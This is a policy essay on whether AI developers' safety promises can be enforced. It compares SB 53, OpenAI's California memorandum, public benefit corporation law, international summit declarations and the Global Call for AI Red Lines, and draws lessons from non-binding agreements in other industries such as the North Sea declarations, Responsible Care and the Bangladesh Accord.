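A cautious lawyer who reads SB 53 will advise a developer to leave out of its framework anything it might fail to do. OpenAI's second framework looks like the result of such advice. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky similarly says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" original policy if he had viewed later changes the way his critics do. If he is typical, campaigners who treat each revision as a betrayal will lead companies to promise less next time.

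The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 seems at first to support this objection. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still ranked first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

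The grades depend a lot on the reviewers' views. The institute campaigns for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Four companies, including Mistral, did not answer its survey, and Mistral complains that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights. The finding about pauses is more reliable because anyone can check it by comparing an old policy with a new one.

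The index doesn't show that enforcement caused the retreat. All four companies face SB 53 and compete with one another, so the index can't separate the law's effect from the market's. The individual cases are more helpful. Google removed its weapons pledge about seven months before SB 53 became law, when nobody could realistically have sued over it. Anthropic weakened the pause commitment in its voluntary policy after it had already written a separate document for the law. One reason it gave was that there was too little regulation, which is close to the opposite of what the objection predicts.

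Companies have a motive to blame competition, since it sounds better than admitting that a pledge had begun to hurt their business. The explanation is still plausible, because a pledge to pause hurts a company mainly when its competitors don't pause. Each company that weakens its commitments also gives the others a reason to do the same, and thezvi describes outsiders asking why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

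The objection therefore seems right about OpenAI's new framework and mostly wrong about the other four changes. Its full effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the promises companies decided not to make.

When a company withdraws a pledge nobody could enforce, campaigners lose no legal claim, but they do lose the company's own words, which are most of what they can use to hold it to account outside court. Legislators also lose a basis for new laws. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If companies had published only what they were sure of doing, those laws might have required less.

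Companies have the strongest incentive to promise less when a law enforces whatever they choose to write. If a law instead required every large developer to test internal models, for example, OpenAI would gain nothing by omitting them from its framework. Such a law would also address Anthropic's complaint about unilateral commitments, at least for the companies it covered.

### When is a company right to change its mind?

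Companies were right to drop some early pledges. In its first tax returns, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but it dropped that line in 2018. That same year, OpenAI warned in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. A court that held OpenAI to the earlier statement might have forced it to publish methods that would help someone build a weapon. Campaigners who want OpenAI to honour both its original openness and its later caution are making demands that sometimes conflict.

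Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when researchers had little experience of testing models for catastrophic risks. A threshold that seemed sensible then could turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company bound by it might work on a minor danger and neglect a worse one. A unilateral pause could also do harm if it only handed the lead to a less careful developer. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy.

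That is a sensible standard, and some of the five changes meet it better than others. New evidence about how to test a model is a good reason to rewrite a test. But Google already understood weapons in 2018 and knew that armed forces would want AI. Its view of the geopolitical situation had changed by 2025, perhaps rightly, but it can't plausibly say that it made the original pledge out of ignorance of the technology.

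Competition is an even weaker reason for abandoning the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI wrote the clause for a race, so being in one doesn't make the promise outdated. OpenAI could still argue that helping a rival would make the race more dangerous, or that no rival deserves its help, but it has not made either argument in public.

The timing of a revision is also evidence of its motive. A company that changes a threshold years before any model reaches it has probably learned something, but one that changes it when a model is about to cross it looks as if it wants to release the model. A notice period for weakening a safety framework, like the one California already has for changes to the PBC's mission, would let developers correct their mistakes and give outsiders time to object before the change took effect.

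## How do these routes compare with international declarations?

International declarations on AI cover far more countries and companies than US charity or consumer law does, but no court will enforce them. Governments issued declarations at AI summits in Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). None of them would help a campaigner stop a particular company from releasing a dangerous model. But getting every developer to follow the same rule will require governments to agree on it, because no company can make that promise for its competitors.

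### What the summit texts require

An international agreement is a binding treaty only if the states that make it intend to create legal obligations. The wording of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) suggests that the 28 countries and the EU that agreed to it didn't. They "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", but don't promise any specific action by a set date. They agreed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities. No company signed. Governments don't have to report on what they have done, and no court or committee can hear a complaint that they have done nothing.

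*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) collects the three texts that governments produced at Seoul. In the main one, the leaders of ten countries and the EU only "note" the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In another, the same leaders say they "intend" to "report progress" on safety science, but don't say to whom or when.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went furthest, planning to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. Business Standard reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed it, but that the US and the UK refused. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025)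 classes the statement as an "NBI", EU shorthand for a non-binding instrument.

The New Delhi declaration attracted much wider support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing it, including the US and China. But the text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and doesn't mention frontier models or risk thresholds.

Some governments became more ambitious in the autumn of 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security in November. According to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), they pledged to look for dangerous capabilities in the most powerful models and to pass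 on warnings when something serious goes wrong. Both calls are more specific than the Bletchley Declaration but are still political statements.

One international agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, is a treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries that join it must report on how they carry it out. But each country has a lot of freedom in how it applies the treaty to private companies, and the treaty doesn't let anyone take an AI developer to an international court.

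### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners have asked governments to turn company promises into international law. CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched at the UN General Assembly that September, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The organisers don't insist on particular red lines, but their examples include giving AI control over nuclear launches and building systems that can copy themselves without permission.

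The organisers want red lines to "build upon and enforce" companies' voluntary commitments. They cite the Seoul commitments as evidence that developers already accept the idea of limits, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as early versions of such limits. This is accountability politics directed at governments, which would have to turn the promises into law. The organisers propose a treaty, national regulators that license models and punish violations, and an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

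One difficulty is that the commitments keep changing. The organisers quote OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer framework OpenAI wrote for regulators contains no equivalent promise, and Anthropic's promise to pause now depends on what its competitors do. A treaty that only enforced whatever companies currently promise would have the same weakness as SB 53. The organisers seem to recognise this, since they say governments would need to harmonise and strengthen the companies' definitions.

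Signing the call has also required little of companies and their staff. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which by June 2026 had still not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

Governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline. The organisers suggested that governments might at least start negotiations by the end of 2026, through a UN resolution or a ministerial statement. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking governments to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted them to finish it within a year.

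### One promise in five instruments

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that the model's safeguards often fail. The developer wants to release it anyway. What could anyone do?

The most relevant summit text is the Seoul ministerial statement, in which ministers recognised that a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making biological weapons could pose severe risks. But they didn't promise to keep such a model off the market, so there is nothing to enforce.

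The companies' pledge at Seoul covers the case almost exactly, since they promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and according to AGORA's copy of the text, their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly. In its case against Google, PauseAI acknowledged that the commitments were "not enforced in any jurisdiction". A state could sue a company for using the pledge to mislead its customers, but the suit would be over the deception rather than the broken pledge.

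SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company put the promise in its safety framework and then broke it. He would have little to enforce if the company had written only that it "may" delay a dangerous model.

An ordinary public benefit corporation's certificate has no terms about releasing models. The directors would have to weigh the danger to the public against profit, and courts would normally accept their judgement. This example is so extreme that a shareholder might persuade a judge that no sensible person would have approved the release. Her chances would be much lower if the tests were ambiguous, as they often are.

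At OpenAI, the California memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee power to halt the release, and the directors may consider only the mission when they decide. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. But because the memorandum doesn't specify which models the committee must block, he would have to show that the directors had let money influence them or had failed to serve the mission at all.

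| Instrument | Duty | Who can sue | Remedy | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers' statement | None to block a release | Nobody | None | The governments that agreed it |
| Seoul company pledge | Don't deploy a model above the company's own thresholds | Nobody, on the pledge alone | None, unless the pledge deceived customers | Each company can change its own approach if it explains why |
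| Safety framework under SB 53 | Follow whatever the framework says about release | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The company, if it publishes the changes and its reasons |
| Ordinary PBC's certificate | Balance profit, the public benefit and the people affected | Shareholders with 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth if the company is listed | An injunction, but rarely damages | The board and a majority of the voting shares |
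| California memorandum | Consider only the mission in safety decisions, and let the committee halt releases | California's attorney general | A court order to comply | OpenAI and the attorney general together, in writing |

The Seoul company pledge has the firmest wording of the five, but it is one of the two that nobody can enforce directly. The memorandum is the hardest for a company to rewrite, and the only one that gives a named group the power to block a release. It is therefore the best place to start for a campaigner worried about OpenAI, though it would be useless against any other developer.

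### What one company's promises can't do

The legal routes that work best against OpenAI depend on facts specific to OpenAI. Seven of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments are headquartered outside the US: Cohere, G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Apart from OpenAI, none of the sixteen is controlled by an American charity, so no attorney general supervises their missions the way California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's.

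SB 53 and consumer law reach further, but they still apply only to developers with a connection to California or to customers there. A foreign developer that gave its models away could have many American users and still earn too little for SB 53's main duties to apply. Even if a court ruled against such a company, the company might have no staff or property in the US against which to enforce the judgment.

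Enforcing one company's promise also leaves its competitors free to do what that company has stopped doing. If OpenAI's committee blocked a dangerous model and a rival released a similar one a month later, the block would have delayed the danger to the public by only a month. Guterres similarly warned in September that voluntary pauses won't solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

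Campaigners also cannot hold a company to a promise it has withdrawn or never made. Google has withdrawn its pledge not to build AI for weapons, so anyone who wants to stop it from doing so has to ask for a new law or treaty. No leading developer is known to have ruled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, though companies' frameworks set some conditions on it. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit it.

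### The case for declarations

Declarations can cover governments, which matters most for military AI. No charity regulator can stop an army from letting AI choose its targets. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody could enforce the agreement in court either, but a campaign against a company couldn't have produced it.

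A declaration can also prepare the way for a law. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says that companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Safety frameworks began as voluntary pledges and are now covered by law in California, where the attorney general can sue over them. This is probably the best argument for declarations, though legislators could have required safety frameworks without a summit.

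Supporters can also say that a declaration doesn't depend on one official. If California elects an attorney general who has no interest in OpenAI's mission, the memorandum will lose most of its force. An international norm might survive a change of government in any one country, but it depends on many officials being willing to act, and the Paris summit showed how easily two important governments can stay out. French president Emmanuel Macron has suggested making acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition of access to markets. That would give a declaration real force, but only because governments would pass laws to back it up.

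### Evidence from other industries

Non-binding declarations have sometimes worked well. In 1987, ministers from the countries around the North Sea agreed to cut the phosphorus and nitrogen reaching vulnerable waters by about half between 1985 and 1995. Most of the countries met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) argues that ministers accepted more ambitious targets because the declarations weren't binding. The EU passed binding rules on waste water and farm nitrates in 1991. The AI summits have produced no commitments as easy to check as the North Sea targets.

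Voluntary norms can also take a long time to become binding law. In 1989 two UN agencies introduced a voluntary scheme under which exporters of certain hazardous chemicals needed the importing country's consent. Governments turned the scheme into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998, and the treaty took effect in 2004. If the risk thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul in 2024 took as long, they would become binding in 2039.

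Governments keep many of their summit promises. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto puts average compliance with the G20 commitments it tracks at about 70%, with partial credit for partial compliance. Like the scores for the White House pledges, that figure doesn't show how much the promises changed behavior, because governments often promise what they already plan to do.

Voluntary industry codes have a worse record. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members between 1988 and 2001, and found that the members' plants produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity. For most of that period the programme had no outside audits,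 and members faced little risk of punishment. The Seoul commitments also lack outside audits and carry little risk of punishment.

Campaigns against individual companies have had measurable effects, especially when governments also applied pressure. In *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), the economists Harrison and Scorse studied Indonesian factories in the 1990s, when activists were targeting Nike and other brands and the US government was pressing Indonesia on workers' rights. The minimum wage doubled, and this increase and the campaigns together raised real wages for unskilled workers at the targeted plants by about 50%. Some of those plants closed, but the others hired enough workers to offset the lost jobs.

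A campaign can also spread from one company to a whole industry if a few firms control the market. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the major soybean traders agreed to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared land in the Brazilian Amazon. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs et al., 2015) found that in the two years before the agreement, nearly 30% of new soy fields there had come from recent deforestation. By 2014 the figure was about 1%. In the neighbouring Cerrado savannah, which the agreement didn't cover, between 11% and 23% of new soy fields each year still replaced native vegetation.

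That is encouraging for anyone who wants the few leading AI developers to adopt a common rule, but it also shows that such a rule does little outside its scope. Antitrust law is another obstacle. In August 2025, Brazil's competition authority ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium while it investigated the agreement as a possible cartel.

The most useful model for AI may be the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 clothing brands signed it after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. The brands agreed to independent inspections of about 1,600 factories, and the unions that signed with them could take a brand to binding arbitration if it didn't meet its obligations. One brand settled a case for $2.3 million in 2018. By the end of that year, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found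 in the initial inspections.

AI developers could sign a similar contract with an independent safety body, promising not to release a model above an agreed threshold and letting the body take them to arbitration if they did. Competition authorities might object, and developers that refused to sign could still release what they liked. But the contract would bind companies in several countries without waiting for a treaty, and the body could enforce it without an attorney general.
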